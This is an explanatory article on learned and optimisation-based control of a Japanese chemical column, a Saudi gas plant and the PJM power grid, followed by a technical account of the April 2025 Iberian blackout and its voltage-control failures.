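The project ran from August 2020 to February 2022, with a subsidy from Japan's industry ministry. Yokogawa (2022) describes how engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained a policy in it. They then checked the policy against live data and past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong. They also asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with the policy's instructions. If the engineers could not explain an action or saw no clear energy benefit, they trained the policy further.

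For the next six months, the software only recommended valve settings, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the control system. The team then let the software control the valves directly. Fixed rules limited what it could do, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch it off and return to ordinary control. These limits applied whether or not the policy had learned to stay within them.

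The software ran the column for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Sakura reports no manual takeover and no product outside specification. Yokogawa called it the first time AI had run a chemical plant for 35 days, which overstates the scope of a test on one column. During the run, several operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They eventually became comfortable with it.

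After a maintenance shutdown, the software resumed control and ran for nearly a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) announced on 30 March that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted it. Sakura says that it has now been in use for more than four years without problems related to the model. Such a long record in ordinary production is rare for a learned controller, and it shows that the policy works outside the weather conditions of the first test.

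Yokogawa's accounts differ on how well the policy worked after the plant changed. In its 2023 announcement, the company claims that the same model could remain in use after the plant was modified during a routine shutdown. But according to its later case study, Yokogawa revised the model using operating data from ENEOS, and the new, more stable version started in April 2022, after the maintenance shutdown. Both accounts could be true if the old model still worked and the engineers had a better one. In that case, though, the year of stable operation is evidence for the revised model, and doesn't show much about whether a policy can keep working unchanged after a plant is modified.

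### Forty per cent less steam than what?

Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials report that the software cut steam use and carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control. According to a footnote to the announcement, the 40% applies only to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level and to the emissions corresponding to that steam. If that steam had hypothetically been a quarter of all the steam the column used, the column's total steam use would have fallen by 10%. The emissions figure is not separate evidence, because it follows from the steam figure.

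Manual control is a weak baseline. An operator who returns to a valve every 15 minutes has to leave a margin for whatever may happen in between, and in this column that margin probably uses extra steam. Operators also have other work and differ in skill, and one of the plant's staff said that a person cannot operate both valves at once. Any automatic controller that adjusted both valves promptly and kept the level steady would remove some of this waste, even without machine learning. Yokogawa also says the software eliminated losses from substandard product, but does not give the rate of such losses under manual control.

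A comparison with a well-tuned model predictive controller, which Lang describes in a 2023 thesis as the current benchmark in advanced process control, would be more informative. Yokogawa argues that advanced process control copes poorly with rapid vaporisation, large changes in raw materials and altered machinery. This criticism is fair for controllers that rely on a simple linear model, but less persuasive for one with a detailed nonlinear model. The team had a detailed model by 2022, because it had built a simulator to train the policy. Running the simulator thousands of times for each decision may be slow, but operators had managed with one adjustment every 15 minutes, so a computer would have had some time to search for a good adjustment.

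Simulated comparisons suggest that the gap would be small. *Benchmark study of reinforcement learning in controlling and optimizing batch processes* (Zhu, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) found that reinforcement learning performed about as well as model predictive control on a simulated bioreactor and a simulated industrial process, with less computing during operation. The result on the vinyl acetate plant was similar. *GP–RL–MPC* (2026) combines the two methods by adding a learned estimate of future value to a predictive controller, and compares the combination with plain predictive control on a simulated reactor.

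No comparison of this kind appears to exist for the Yokkaichi column. The staff's failed attempts to automate it are some evidence in favour of reinforcement learning, since they knew the column and wanted it automated. But without knowing how much effort went into those attempts, we can't tell how much of the saving came from reinforcement learning and how much from automating the valves at all. A trial to find out would be simple to arrange. The plant could alternate between the two controllers by the week, as Luo and colleagues alternated theirs by the day, and meter all the steam.

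### Several agents at Fadhili

On 29 October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger installation at the Fadhili gas plant of the Saudi oil company Aramco. The system controls acid gas removal, which takes hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas. Usually, the natural gas flows up through a column while a solution of amines, which bind the acidic gases, flows down. Steam then heats the solution in a second column to drive off the gases, and pumps return it to the first.

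The two columns depend on each other. Circulating more amine makes the gas easier to clean but takes more steam and pumping power. Using less steam leaves more acid gas in the returning solution, which then absorbs less. A controller that saved steam in the second column without regard to the first could therefore cause the gas to miss its specification.

Yokogawa uses several FKDPP policies, which it describes as coordinated agents. These are trained control rules and do not involve a language model. According to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents*, Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator, evaluated them, and connected them to the plant's control system so that its existing safety functions still applied. It introduced them in three phases, section by section, until they controlled the core of the process.

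How the agents coordinate is unclear. Gopalakrishnan describes them both as complementing each other and as working independently. *Local control is all you need* describes a method that gives each policy the measurements from its own region of a plant and lets the policies share their actions and pass messages. In the simulated vinyl acetate plant, this method outperformed those it was compared with, but neither company has said that Fadhili uses it. Whether the agents coordinate matters for extending the approach, because independent agents that happen not to interfere with each other in one unit may well do so in a bigger one.

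The companies initially reported 10–15% less amine and steam use, about 5% less power use, a more stable process and much less manual intervention. They give no baseline, so it is unclear whether the agents replaced manual adjustments, ordinary control loops or advanced process control, or how the comparison allowed for weather and gas composition. The plant reuses its amine, so lower "amine usage" could mean a lower circulation rate or fewer purchases to replace losses. A lower circulation rate would fit better with the similar saving in steam.

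A detailed evaluation was still under way at the time of the announcement, and neither its results nor an independent assessment appears to have been published since. Engineer Live and Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* repeat the percentages from the announcement. The figures are plausible, and less striking than the 40% at Yokkaichi, but they are too thinly documented to show that several learned controllers can coordinate better than one predictive controller covering the same unit.

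### What the operators still do

In both plants the software has a well-defined job within a much larger operation.

| Task | ENEOS Materials column | Fadhili acid gas removal |
|---|---|---|
| Routine adjustments | Software moves two valves to keep the level within ±5% of target | Several agents control the core process |
| Supervision | Operators monitor the column and can stop the software | Operators intervene less often than before |
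| Emergency protection | Existing alarms, interlocks and shutdown systems | The control system's existing safety functions |
| Start-up and shutdown | No role reported for the software | No role reported for the agents |
| Production targets and the rest of the plant | No role reported for the software | No role reported for the agents |

The published results for both sites concern a plant that is already running. They omit start-up and shutdown, which is a serious gap for anyone who hopes to automate a whole plant. During these phases, temperatures, flows and levels pass through ranges that normal operation avoids, and the order of steps matters as much as the valve positions. At Yokkaichi, the first run ended before the maintenance shutdown, and the revised software went into use after it.

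People also decide what the software should aim for. Takamitsu Matsubara, the Nara professor who helped develop FKDPP, calls reward function design the key to reinforcement learning and credits the stable year at Yokkaichi to the process knowledge built into the reward function. Someone therefore had to decide how to weigh a steadier level against saving steam, and would have to decide again if fuel prices or product specifications changed enough.

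Kanokogi says that control-room staff still have to monitor the process, as they do with conventional automation. Aramco took a similar position a year after the Fadhili announcement. MEED's *Industrial AI drives a new era of value realisation* (2026) describes the company's agents in general as acting autonomously within set limits, with a human in the loop. "Human in the loop" could also describe agents that only advise operators, which would not fit Yokogawa's description of direct control at Fadhili.

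The staff at Yokkaichi want to narrow the column's level band from ±5% to about ±2%, and to try the software on the polymerisation plant downstream, where butadiene becomes rubber. They expect that to be difficult.

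## The software that dispatches power plants across a grid

The learned controllers at Yokkaichi and Fadhili each run one unit of a larger plant. Grid operators have used computers for decades to coordinate hundreds of generators, mostly through mathematical optimisation. PJM Interconnection is a transmission system operator, which means it runs a high-voltage grid and is responsible for its security. Its grid covers all or part of 13 US states and Washington, D.C. Other companies own the power plants, and PJM's software works out which plants should run and how much each should produce, at the lowest total cost that keeps the grid secure.

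At the end of 2025, PJM supplied more than 67 million people, using 185,989 MW of generating capacity and 88,417 miles of transmission lines. MISO, a neighbouring operator of similar size, had 6,427 generating units according to a fact sheet from 2017 or earlier. MISO's optimisation software needs a table of how much each resource's output affects each line. Chen and Harrison report in *MISO R&D on Improving Market Clearing Software for Future Market Enhancements* (2018) that merging resources with identical effects could cut this table from 10 million non-zero entries to 2 or 3 million.

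### From the day before to the next two seconds

*Energy & Ancillary Services Market Operations* (PJM, 2025) describes the market side of the process. *Balancing Operations* (PJM, 2026) covers the control room, in a revision due to take effect in December 2026. The programs form layers, much like those of a chemical plant.

| How often | Program | What it works out | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
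| Daily | Day-ahead market | Which plants run in each hour | PJM publishes the schedule |
| Several times a day | Reliability commitment | Extra plants to start | PJM notifies the owners |
| During the day, looking up to 2 hours ahead | Intermediate-term dispatch | Plants worth starting or stopping soon | Dispatchers decide |
| 5 minutes | Real-time dispatch | Output of each running plant | A dispatcher approves, then software sends the instructions |
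| 4–5 minutes | Transfer limit calculator | Safe flow across selected boundaries | An alarm sounds if the flow is too high |
| 1–2 minutes | Security analysis | Line flows after each of a list of failures | An alarm sounds if a line would overload |
| About 1 minute | State estimator | Present flows and voltages | Other programs use them |
| 2 seconds | Automatic generation control | Small corrections to output | The signal goes out without approval |

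Plant owners submit offers by 11:00 the day before. An offer gives the price of starting a plant, keeping it running and producing each megawatt-hour, along with physical limits such as the minimum running time. PJM publishes the results by about 13:30. The main calculation is unit commitment, which means choosing the plants to run each hour.

The software has to schedule the hours together because the cheapest plant depends on how long it will run. Suppose the grid needs another 200 MW. Plant A costs $10,000 to start and $30 per megawatt-hour, while plant B costs nothing to start and $60 per megawatt-hour. For one hour B is cheaper, at $12,000 against $16,000. For three hours A is cheaper, at $28,000 against $36,000. If each of MISO's 6,427 units needed a yes-or-no decision for every hour of the day, the software would have about 154,000 decisions to make. Solvers use a method called branch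 and bound. They split the problem on one decision at a time and discard a branch once they can prove that it contains nothing cheaper than the best schedule found so far. They usually stop when that schedule's cost is within a small percentage, called the optimality gap, of a proven lower bound. Chen and Harrison discuss gaps of 0.5% and 0.1%. On a day that costs $100 million, the difference between those gaps is $400,000.

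The day-ahead market covers only the demand that buyers have bid for, so PJM then checks the schedule against its own forecast and commits more plants if necessary. It aims to repeat this check at 9:00, 14:15 and 18:00 on the day itself. Each check comes before a deadline for gas-fired plants to book pipeline deliveries.

Once the day begins, everything depends on knowing the present state. Meters are slightly inconsistent, and some fail. Suppose the meters at a junction show 100 MW flowing in and 60 and 45 MW flowing out. These readings can't all be right, since the flows must balance. State estimation finds the physically possible state that best fits all the readings, usually by solving

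minimise Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ² over the measurements i

where x is the state of the grid, zᵢ is a reading, hᵢ(x) is what that meter should show if the state is x, and σᵢ is the meter's typical error. With three equally good meters, the answer here is about 101.7 MW in and 58.3 and 43.3 MW out. If one meter fails, the other two still determine its reading. PJM's estimator does this for the whole grid about once a minute.

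Real-time dispatch, or economic dispatch, uses this estimate to set each plant's output for a moment about ten minutes ahead. It first works out where each plant will be in five minutes. For example, a plant producing 400 MW that can change by 10 MW a minute and is heading for 480 MW will be at 450 MW. It can then move up to 50 MW either way in the remaining five minutes, so its next instruction can be anywhere from 400 to 500 MW. Like model predictive control, this corrects for plants that lag behind. But it optimises for only one moment at a time, so the layers above have to prepare for the evening peak.

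### Corrections every two seconds

Demand also changes between dispatches. If it exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops below 60 hertz. Governors on the machines respond within seconds by raising output, without any central instruction. Automatic generation control then restores the balance in the area that caused the problem. It calculates the area control error (ACE):

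ACE = (NI_A − NI_S) − 10B · (F_A − F_S) − I_ME

NI_A and NI_S are the actual and scheduled net exports in megawatts, F_A and F_S are the actual and scheduled frequencies in hertz, and I_ME corrects for meter errors. B is the number of megawatts the area should contribute for each tenth of a hertz of frequency deviation, expressed as a negative number.

Suppose B is −1,500 and a 600 MW plant fails inside PJM. The frequency falls by 0.02 hertz, PJM's other plants add 300 MW and neighbours add the remaining 300 MW, so PJM's net exports are 300 MW below schedule. ACE is then −300 − 300 = −600, which matches the lost output. If the same plant had failed in a neighbouring area, PJM's plants would still have added 300 MW, but this would have raised its net exports to 300 MW above schedule. ACE would be 300 − 300 = 0, so PJM's control would leave the extra exports in place. Each area can therefore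 calculate its own imbalance without data from inside the others.

PJM calculates this every two seconds, smooths it and sends the result to the owners of plants that provide the correction service. Their systems pass it on to the plants, which makes this a closed loop spanning many owners. The US reliability standard *Balancing Authority Control* requires operators to collect the data at least every six seconds.

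The five-minute dispatch is formally advisory. *Five Minute Dispatch and Pricing* (Baizman, 2019), a set of PJM training slides, lists about 70 seconds for solving a case and about 2.5 for approving it. Dispatchers look for unusually high or low values, check that generation is moving in the right direction and rely on experience. They can catch a wildly wrong answer this way, but nobody could check hundreds of outputs in that time, so in practice the optimiser makes most of the individual decisions.

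### The problem the optimiser solves

Once the commitment is fixed, a simplified form of the dispatch problem is

minimise Σ cᵢ · pᵢ over the running plants i

subject to:

- Σ pᵢ = D (supply meets demand)
- pᵢ,min ≤ pᵢ ≤ pᵢ,max for every plant i
- −Fₗ ≤ fₗ(p) ≤ Fₗ for every line l
- −Eₗ ≤ fₗ,ₖ(p) ≤ Eₗ for every line l and every single failure k

Here cᵢ is the offer price of plant i, pᵢ is its output, and D is demand including losses. The flow on line l is fₗ(p) in normal operation and fₗ,ₖ(p) just after failure k. Each line has a normal limit Fₗ and an emergency limit Eₗ, as in *Enhanced Energy Management System with Corrective Transmission Switching Strategy* (Li and Hedman, 2018). PJM's version also schedules reserves and enforces ramp-rate limits.

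The last condition is N-1 security, the rule that the grid must stay within its limits after the loss of any single element. A grid with 5,000 lines and 5,000 possible failures has 25 million such conditions, nearly all of which make no difference on a given day. MISO's day-ahead software therefore alternates between optimising and analysing the network, so the optimiser doesn't have to include every condition from the start.

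A simple example shows what the rule costs. Two parallel lines, each able to carry 300 MW, connect a town that uses 500 MW to a plant whose power costs $20 per megawatt-hour. The town also has its own plant, whose power costs $50 per megawatt-hour.

| Rule | Flow on each line | Flow on one line if the other fails | Local plant | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No N-1 security | 250 MW | 500 MW | 0 MW | $10,000 |
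| N-1 security | 150 MW | 300 MW | 200 MW | $16,000 |
| N-1 with a 360 MW emergency limit | 180 MW | 360 MW | 140 MW | $14,200 |

Without the N-1 security rule, the cheap plant supplies everything. If one line fails, the other has to carry 500 MW, and its protection will probably disconnect it too, which cuts off the town. The rule caps the transfer at 300 MW, which costs 6,000 dollars an hour even if no line fails. If the lines can safely carry more for a short time, the cap can be higher, but after a failure an operator or automatic system must reduce the flow before the surviving line overheats.

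The cap also makes electricity worth more in the town. Another megawatt-hour there would have to come from the local plant at $50, while one at the other end of the lines costs $20. One more megawatt of secure transfer capacity would save $30 an hour, so the optimisation also shows where reinforcing the grid would be worth most. PJM calculates local prices like these for its whole grid every five minutes.

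### What the linear approximation leaves out

The flows in this problem are usually linear functions of plant output, which makes it solvable in seconds. Real alternating-current lines are more complicated. The power flow P on a line without losses is

P = (V₁ · V₂ / X) · sin(θ₁ − θ₂)

where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at its ends, X is its reactance (its opposition to alternating current), and θ₁ − θ₂ is how far the voltage wave at one end is ahead of the wave at the other. Engineers call the usual simplification the DC approximation. It fixes every voltage at its nominal value of 1 and replaces the sine with the angle itself:

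P ≈ (θ₁ − θ₂) / X

Replacing the sine with the angle itself causes an error of only about 0.5% at 10 degrees and 5% at 30. Treating the voltages as constant is more serious. If the voltage at both ends falls by 10%, the line carries 19% less power at the same angle, but the linear model shows no change. The model also omits reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that does no net work but raises or lowers voltage.

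Optimising with the full equations is hard because their products of voltages and sines make the region of permitted dispatches curved and may split it into separate pieces. A solver can then stop at a dispatch that is better than everything near it but worse than another one elsewhere. This can't happen in a linear problem, where any mix of two permitted dispatches is also permitted, so a solver that keeps moving toward lower cost will end at the best solution. N-1 security adds another set of the full equations for every failure, and unit commitment adds the yes-or-no decisions.

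PJM's state estimator uses the full equations, but only to find the grid's present state, which is much easier than choosing the best one. A separate program calculates how much power can cross selected boundaries before voltage would collapse, subtracts a margin and gives the dispatchers a limit in megawatts. The optimiser can then avoid voltage collapse without representing voltage. But somebody has to choose the boundaries beforehand, and these limits are little help against excessive voltage, which was the problem in Spain in April 2025. Chen and Harrison list as an open question for MISO whether the DC approximation will remain sufficient.

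### Limits that miss their purpose

An optimiser accounts only for the limits people write into it. In one case described by Chen and Harrison, software at the grid operator MISO had reduced output in a zone to relieve an overloaded part of the grid. This left the plants there with spare capacity, so the software assigned them about 600 MW of fast reserve, roughly three-quarters of the total. Most of this reserve was useless, because calling on it would have overloaded the grid again.

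Requiring each zone to hold some reserve didn't solve the problem. In a day-ahead test, imports into one zone could not exceed 750 MW after its largest plant failed and the reserves responded. Without a zonal requirement, they would have reached 839 MW. Requiring 284 MW of reserve inside the zone raised the local reserve price from $7 to $1,106.50 and left imports at 841 MW. When the engineers instead constrained the post-failure flow directly in the optimisation, it held imports to 750 MW, mainly by changing how much the plants produced, and the reserve price was about $15. MISO had introduced this kind of constraint in 2011.

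Software errors can have similar effects. In October 2025, PJM introduced a redesigned market for the two-second correction service. According to Monitoring Analytics (2026), PJM's independent market monitor, the software wrongly treated plants providing the service in one half-hour as unable to ramp as required in the next. It often dropped coal and gas plants after a single half-hour, which reduced supply and inflated prices from 1 to 23 October. An experienced dispatcher looking for strange values might easily miss this error, because each schedule could look reasonable on its own.

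### Learned forecasts and faster solving

Some grid operators already use machine learning routinely to forecast demand. Baizman's slides show that by 2019 a neural network was supplying PJM's real-time dispatch with a six-hour demand forecast, updated every five minutes. Forecasting is a fairly safe use of machine learning because operators can compare forecasts with actual demand within minutes and the optimiser still enforces the limits. But adoption is uneven. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an International Energy Agency survey in which only 23% of grid operators reported using AI in daily operations such as demand forecasting. Operators said they preferred software to have an advisory role in critical decisions.

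Most recent research on faster solving concerns unit commitment. In one approach, a program trained on past schedules predicts which plants will run. *Learning to Fix* (2026) explains how these predictions can shrink the problem. If the program puts a plant's chance of running in a given hour above, say, 90%, it fixes that decision and leaves the uncertain ones to the ordinary solver. In 2018, Chen and Harrison had already suggested taking such hints from past solutions.

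Predicting the whole schedule works much less well, as published results show. If a schedule has 1,000 independent decisions and the program gets each one right 99.9% of the time, the whole schedule is right only 37% of the time. One wrong decision may leave too little supply in some hour or stop a plant before its minimum running time is over.

| Method and test | Before repair or solving | Final result |
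|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour predictor, benchmark of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) | Not reported | 20.8 times faster on average, with a mean optimality gap of 0.48% |
| Transformer predictor, same benchmark | 31.6% of schedules feasible | All feasible, with a median cost about 0.07% above the reference |
| Predictor with a repair step, 118-point test grid | 5% of schedules feasible | All feasible, 161 times faster, cost within 2.9% of the solver's |

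*Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark* (2026), which reviews earlier work, reports the two EPRI results. The nearest-neighbour method won the competition run by EPRI, a US research institute for the power industry. *When Does Learned Constraint Selection Pay in Security-Constrained Optimisation* (2026) reports the result on the 118-point grid. The speed-up there is impressive, but the original time was only 9.6 seconds, cut to 0.06, and the reference schedules could themselves be up to 5% from the optimum. An extra cost of 2.9% would be unacceptable in a market where people argue over tenths of a percent. The test days also followed only eight basic patterns of demand, and the speed advantage was smaller on a 500-point grid. The EPRI winner's gap of 0.48% is much closer to what a market operator could use.

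Keeping the solver means that every limit is still checked. A wrongly fixed decision can make the schedule more expensive or leave the solver without a solution, but it can't make the solver accept a schedule that breaks a limit. However, the solver's proof of near-optimality applies only to the smaller problem left after those decisions are fixed. *Structure-Aware Commitment Reduction for Network-Constrained Unit Commitment with Solver-Preserving Guarantees* (2026) uses a large language model to choose which decisions to fix and reports solutions about ten times faster on difficult test cases, at close to optimal cost. It also warns that such models are unreliable when asked for a complete schedule.

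None of these results comes from a live market, and machine learning is not the only way to save time. Chen and Harrison report that reformulating the constraints cut the solving time of MISO's production software by 30%. If learned methods reach production, the most valuable use of the time they save may be to plan for more scenarios. In 2018, MISO's software planned for a single forecast, though its researchers were considering optimising over many.

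Grid foundation models, which have a similar aim, are large neural networks trained on voltages, power flows and frequencies under many conditions, so that they can estimate the result of a new situation without solving the physical equations again. The trade magazine POWER reported in July 2026 that Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory claimed speed-ups of up to a thousandfold for studies of whether new data centres can connect to the grid. These studies now take months or years. The article gives no error rates. The US Department of Energy has funded several related projects, but nearly all are in a first phase that tests whether the idea works. For studies that screen thousands of cases, a small error rate may be tolerable if engineers check the worst cases with conventional software. Dispatch leaves less room for error, because an overload that the model misses could occur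 on the real grid.

### What dispatchers still decide

PJM's dispatchers adjust the software's inputs as well as approving its solutions. They enter a load bias, a correction in megawatts for errors in the forecasts of demand, wind, solar power and imports, or for plants that aren't following instructions. The software spreads the correction across the region and produces several solutions with different values, and the dispatchers choose among them. They also enter schedules for hydroelectric plants and can change how strictly the program enforces a line limit. As in other advisory use, the software's record therefore partly reflects the dispatchers' decisions.

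Operators also decide whether to start plants that the intermediate-term program recommends. In 2018, operators at MISO were committing some plants outside the market. Some of these plants were needed for voltage and local reliability, so operators were manually handling part of what the linear model left out. Engineers were adding constraints to the software to reduce this manual work.

PJM's dispatcher makes the biggest decisions after a sudden loss of generation. The dispatcher estimates how much was lost and where, then selects which zones should respond and what share of their fast reserve to use (25, 50, 75 or 100%). The control system signals the owners, and the dispatcher then sends them all a message. If the extra power might overload a line, the dispatcher must limit the request to certain areas. Area control error (ACE) must return to zero, or to its level before the event, within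 15 minutes.

Dispatchers also need to cope if the optimiser fails. Under PJM's rules, the real-time market counts as suspended if the software fails to produce dispatch prices for seven or more of the twelve five-minute intervals in an hour. The rules set out how to calculate prices afterwards, but people have to balance the grid in the meantime. The control room keeps direct telephone lines, mobile phones and a satellite system for reaching the plants' owners.

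## The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power. The outage affected more than 50 million people and lasted up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. The official investigation concerns conventional controls, not a failure of AI. Excessive voltage caused the blackout, and the linear models behind most dispatch software leave out voltage. Many automatic devices on the grid were each following a local rule, but nothing coordinated them to keep the voltage down.

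ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, led by engineers from Austria and Hungary. The panel published its 472-page final report on 20 March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls the event Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first of its kind. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that it could not establish why some plants had disconnected, because their owners had no fault records.

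### Voltage and reactive power

Voltage is roughly the electrical equivalent of water pressure. On Europe's alternating-current grid, it swings through a full cycle 50 times a second. When the current swings in time with the voltage, all the power does useful work. Coils and capacitors shift the current out of time, so some energy flows into them and back out in every cycle. Engineers call this flow reactive power and measure it in megavars (Mvar). Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. The effect is mostly local, so spare equipment in the north of Spain does little to control voltage in the south.

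A power line does both. Its net absorption is approximately

Q = X · I² − B · V²

where I is the current, V is the voltage, X is the line's reactance and B measures how strongly the line acts as a capacitor. Suppose that a busy line absorbs 80 Mvar through the first term and supplies 60 through the second, a net absorption of 20. If the current halves, the first term falls to a quarter, or 20 Mvar, and the line now supplies 40. Lightly loaded lines therefore push the voltage up.

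Operators can lower the voltage by switching on shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. Generators can also lower it by continuously adjusting how much they absorb, as can inverters, the power electronics that connect solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines to the grid. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) gives typical response times of a few hundred milliseconds for generators and tens to a few hundred milliseconds for inverters.

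### From oscillations to collapse

Voltages had been unusually variable since about 9:00 that morning. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, two episodes of oscillation followed. From 12:03 to 12:08, the Iberian grid swung 0.63 times a second, an oscillation the panel traced to power electronics in southern Spain. From 12:19 to 12:22, large parts of the European grid swung against each other once every five seconds.

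Operators in Spain and France damped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines inside Spain. They also switched a direct-current link between the two countries to a fixed power flow, which Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's transmission system operator, describes as highly effective for damping oscillations. These measures also raised the voltage, because lower exports left the lines lightly loaded and each reconnected line supplied more reactive power. By 12:32 the oscillations had subsided and voltages on the 400 kV grid were below 420 kV, within the permitted range.

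| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and voltages climb |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Plants producing 727 MW disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Plants producing 928 MW disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
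| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have opened |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |

The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 Mvar of reactive power. When they disconnected, the voltage at neighbouring plants rose further. Some of those plants then disconnected too, which further reduced the absorption of reactive power. The three large disconnections removed 2,010 MW of generation, equal to about 8% of Spain's load.

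Generators across continental Europe turn in step, which is called synchronism. A line carries more power as the voltage wave at its receiving end falls further behind the wave at its sending end, up to a lag of 90 degrees. Beyond that, it carries less. As Spanish plants disconnected, the Iberian generators fell behind the rest of Europe. Once the lag passed 90 degrees, the connecting lines could no longer pull them back into step, and protective relays opened the lines.

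### Why load shedding could not stop it

Both countries have automatic schemes that disconnect blocks of customers when the frequency falls. This is the right response to a shortage of generation because it reduces demand to match supply. But when the voltage is already too high, disconnecting customers raises it further, because the lines carry less load and absorb less reactive power, and the customers' own equipment no longer absorbs any. More plants then disconnect.

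The panel found that the load-shedding schemes worked as designed. Albustami and Taha simulated a similar collapse, in which load shedding cut off 6.6 GW of demand in half a second. Voltages at the renewable plants then rose to 31% above nominal, and the ten plants still running all disconnected.

UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's conclusion that Spain and Portugal would have lost synchronism "even with significantly higher inertia values". Inertia, the energy stored in heavy rotating generators, slows changes in frequency, and many commentators blamed the blackout on a lack of it.

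### The faults in voltage control

Most of Spain's renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, which means that they kept reactive power in constant proportion to their output:

Q = P · tan(arccos(pf))

Here P is the plant's output and pf is the power factor. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 Mvar for each megawatt it produces. The 500 MW reduction before the first disconnection therefore removed about 100 Mvar of absorption in 48 seconds, when the grid needed more. The plants' controls did not respond to voltage, and the rules did not limit how fast plants could change their output, for instance when a new market schedule began. According to pv Europe, the renewable energy associations replied that the law did not allow their plants to take part in voltage control.

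Conventional plants had to support the voltage under an operating procedure from 2000 called P.O. 7.4. Each plant calculated its own reactive power target from a formula, and Red Eléctrica checked the result afterwards using 12 samples an hour. A plant passed if nine samples were good, so it could miss its target for a quarter of every hour. The procedure set no required response speed and no financial penalty. On the morning of the blackout, several plants did not meet even this standard, although the panel did not rule on whether they had broken the procedure.

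According to Albustami and Taha, just before the final voltage rise, the fixed-power-factor plants in southern Spain were absorbing 2,300 Mvar of reactive power, while the conventional plants were absorbing only 74 Mvar. Most of the grid's absorption therefore came from plants that would absorb less whenever their output fell, regardless of the voltage.

Operators switched the shunt reactors by hand. About 58% of reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel's media briefing. Operators had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier because the oscillations had also produced periods of low voltage. The share connected may have been smaller in the south. Albustami and Taha give 1,300 Mvar connected and 2,700 Mvar out of service, so about a third of the southern capacity was connected if both figures cover only the south. The panel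 judged manual switching too slow for the last 38 seconds.

The plants' protective relay settings made matters worse. Some relays disconnected plants at voltages below those the rules required them to withstand, or did so instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Digital Substation reports that at least ten disconnections did not comply with the requirements. When the cascade began, the 400 kV side of the transformer at Granada was at 417.9 kV, about 4.5% above nominal, which would have looked acceptable to someone watching only the 400 kV grid. But the relay measured the voltage on the 220 kV side, where the transformer's fixed ratio made it higher relative to nominal, and it was set to act at 10% above nominal.

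Spain also allowed the 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, while the European standard range ends at 420 kV. Plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so the margin was at most 5 kV. A 420 kV limit would have left a margin of 15 to 20 kV. But the voltage was below 420 kV at 12:32, so a stricter limit alone would not have required anyone to act then.

### Local rules at cross purposes

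Most of these devices worked as their designers or owners had set them to, but each responded to one local measurement, and the combined effect of their responses caused the problem.

| Device | What it responded to | Effect on the grid that day |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable plant at fixed power factor | Its own output | Absorbed less reactive power as its output fell |
| Overvoltage relay at a plant | Voltage at the plant | Disconnected the plant and ended its absorption |
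| Rooftop solar inverter | Voltage at the house | Stopped generating, which changed the flows and left some lines with less load |
| Load-shedding relay | Frequency | Took customers off lines that were already lightly loaded |

An overvoltage relay is an interlock that protects a plant by disconnecting it from the grid. Disconnecting equipment is usually safe in a factory, but when grid voltage is too high, each plant that disconnects puts the next one at greater risk. A relay can't account for this because it has no information about the plants around it. Engineers therefore have to set up voltage control in advance to act sooner and more strongly than the relays, and in Spain that arrangement was too weak.

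The grid operators also could not see the rooftop systems. Data from two inverter manufacturers showed that many switched off as the voltage rose. Each was tiny, but together the shutdowns probably account for part of a 317 MW increase in the net demand of local networks during the last minute.

### Would better voltage control have prevented it?

The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Albustami and Taha tested individual changes in their own model. It has 2,000 connection points and imitates the mechanism of the blackout, but does not represent Spain's actual grid. Each run starts when the renewable plants reduce their output, and times are measured from that point.

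| Change to the model | Renewable plants disconnected before separation | Separation from the neighbouring grid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | After 19 seconds |
| Plants regulate voltage | 0 | None |
| Plants do not reduce their output | 0 | None |
| Absorption continues after a plant disconnects | 6 | After 55 seconds |
| Most exposed plant starts 4 percentage points below its relay limit, not 1 | 1 | After 82 seconds |
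| Plants have no overvoltage relays | 0 | After 84 seconds |

In the model, voltage regulation by the renewable plants prevented the collapse, while wider margins only delayed it. Removing the relays stopped the plants from disconnecting in a cascade, but the area still separated after a slowly growing oscillation, so the model had other weaknesses too.

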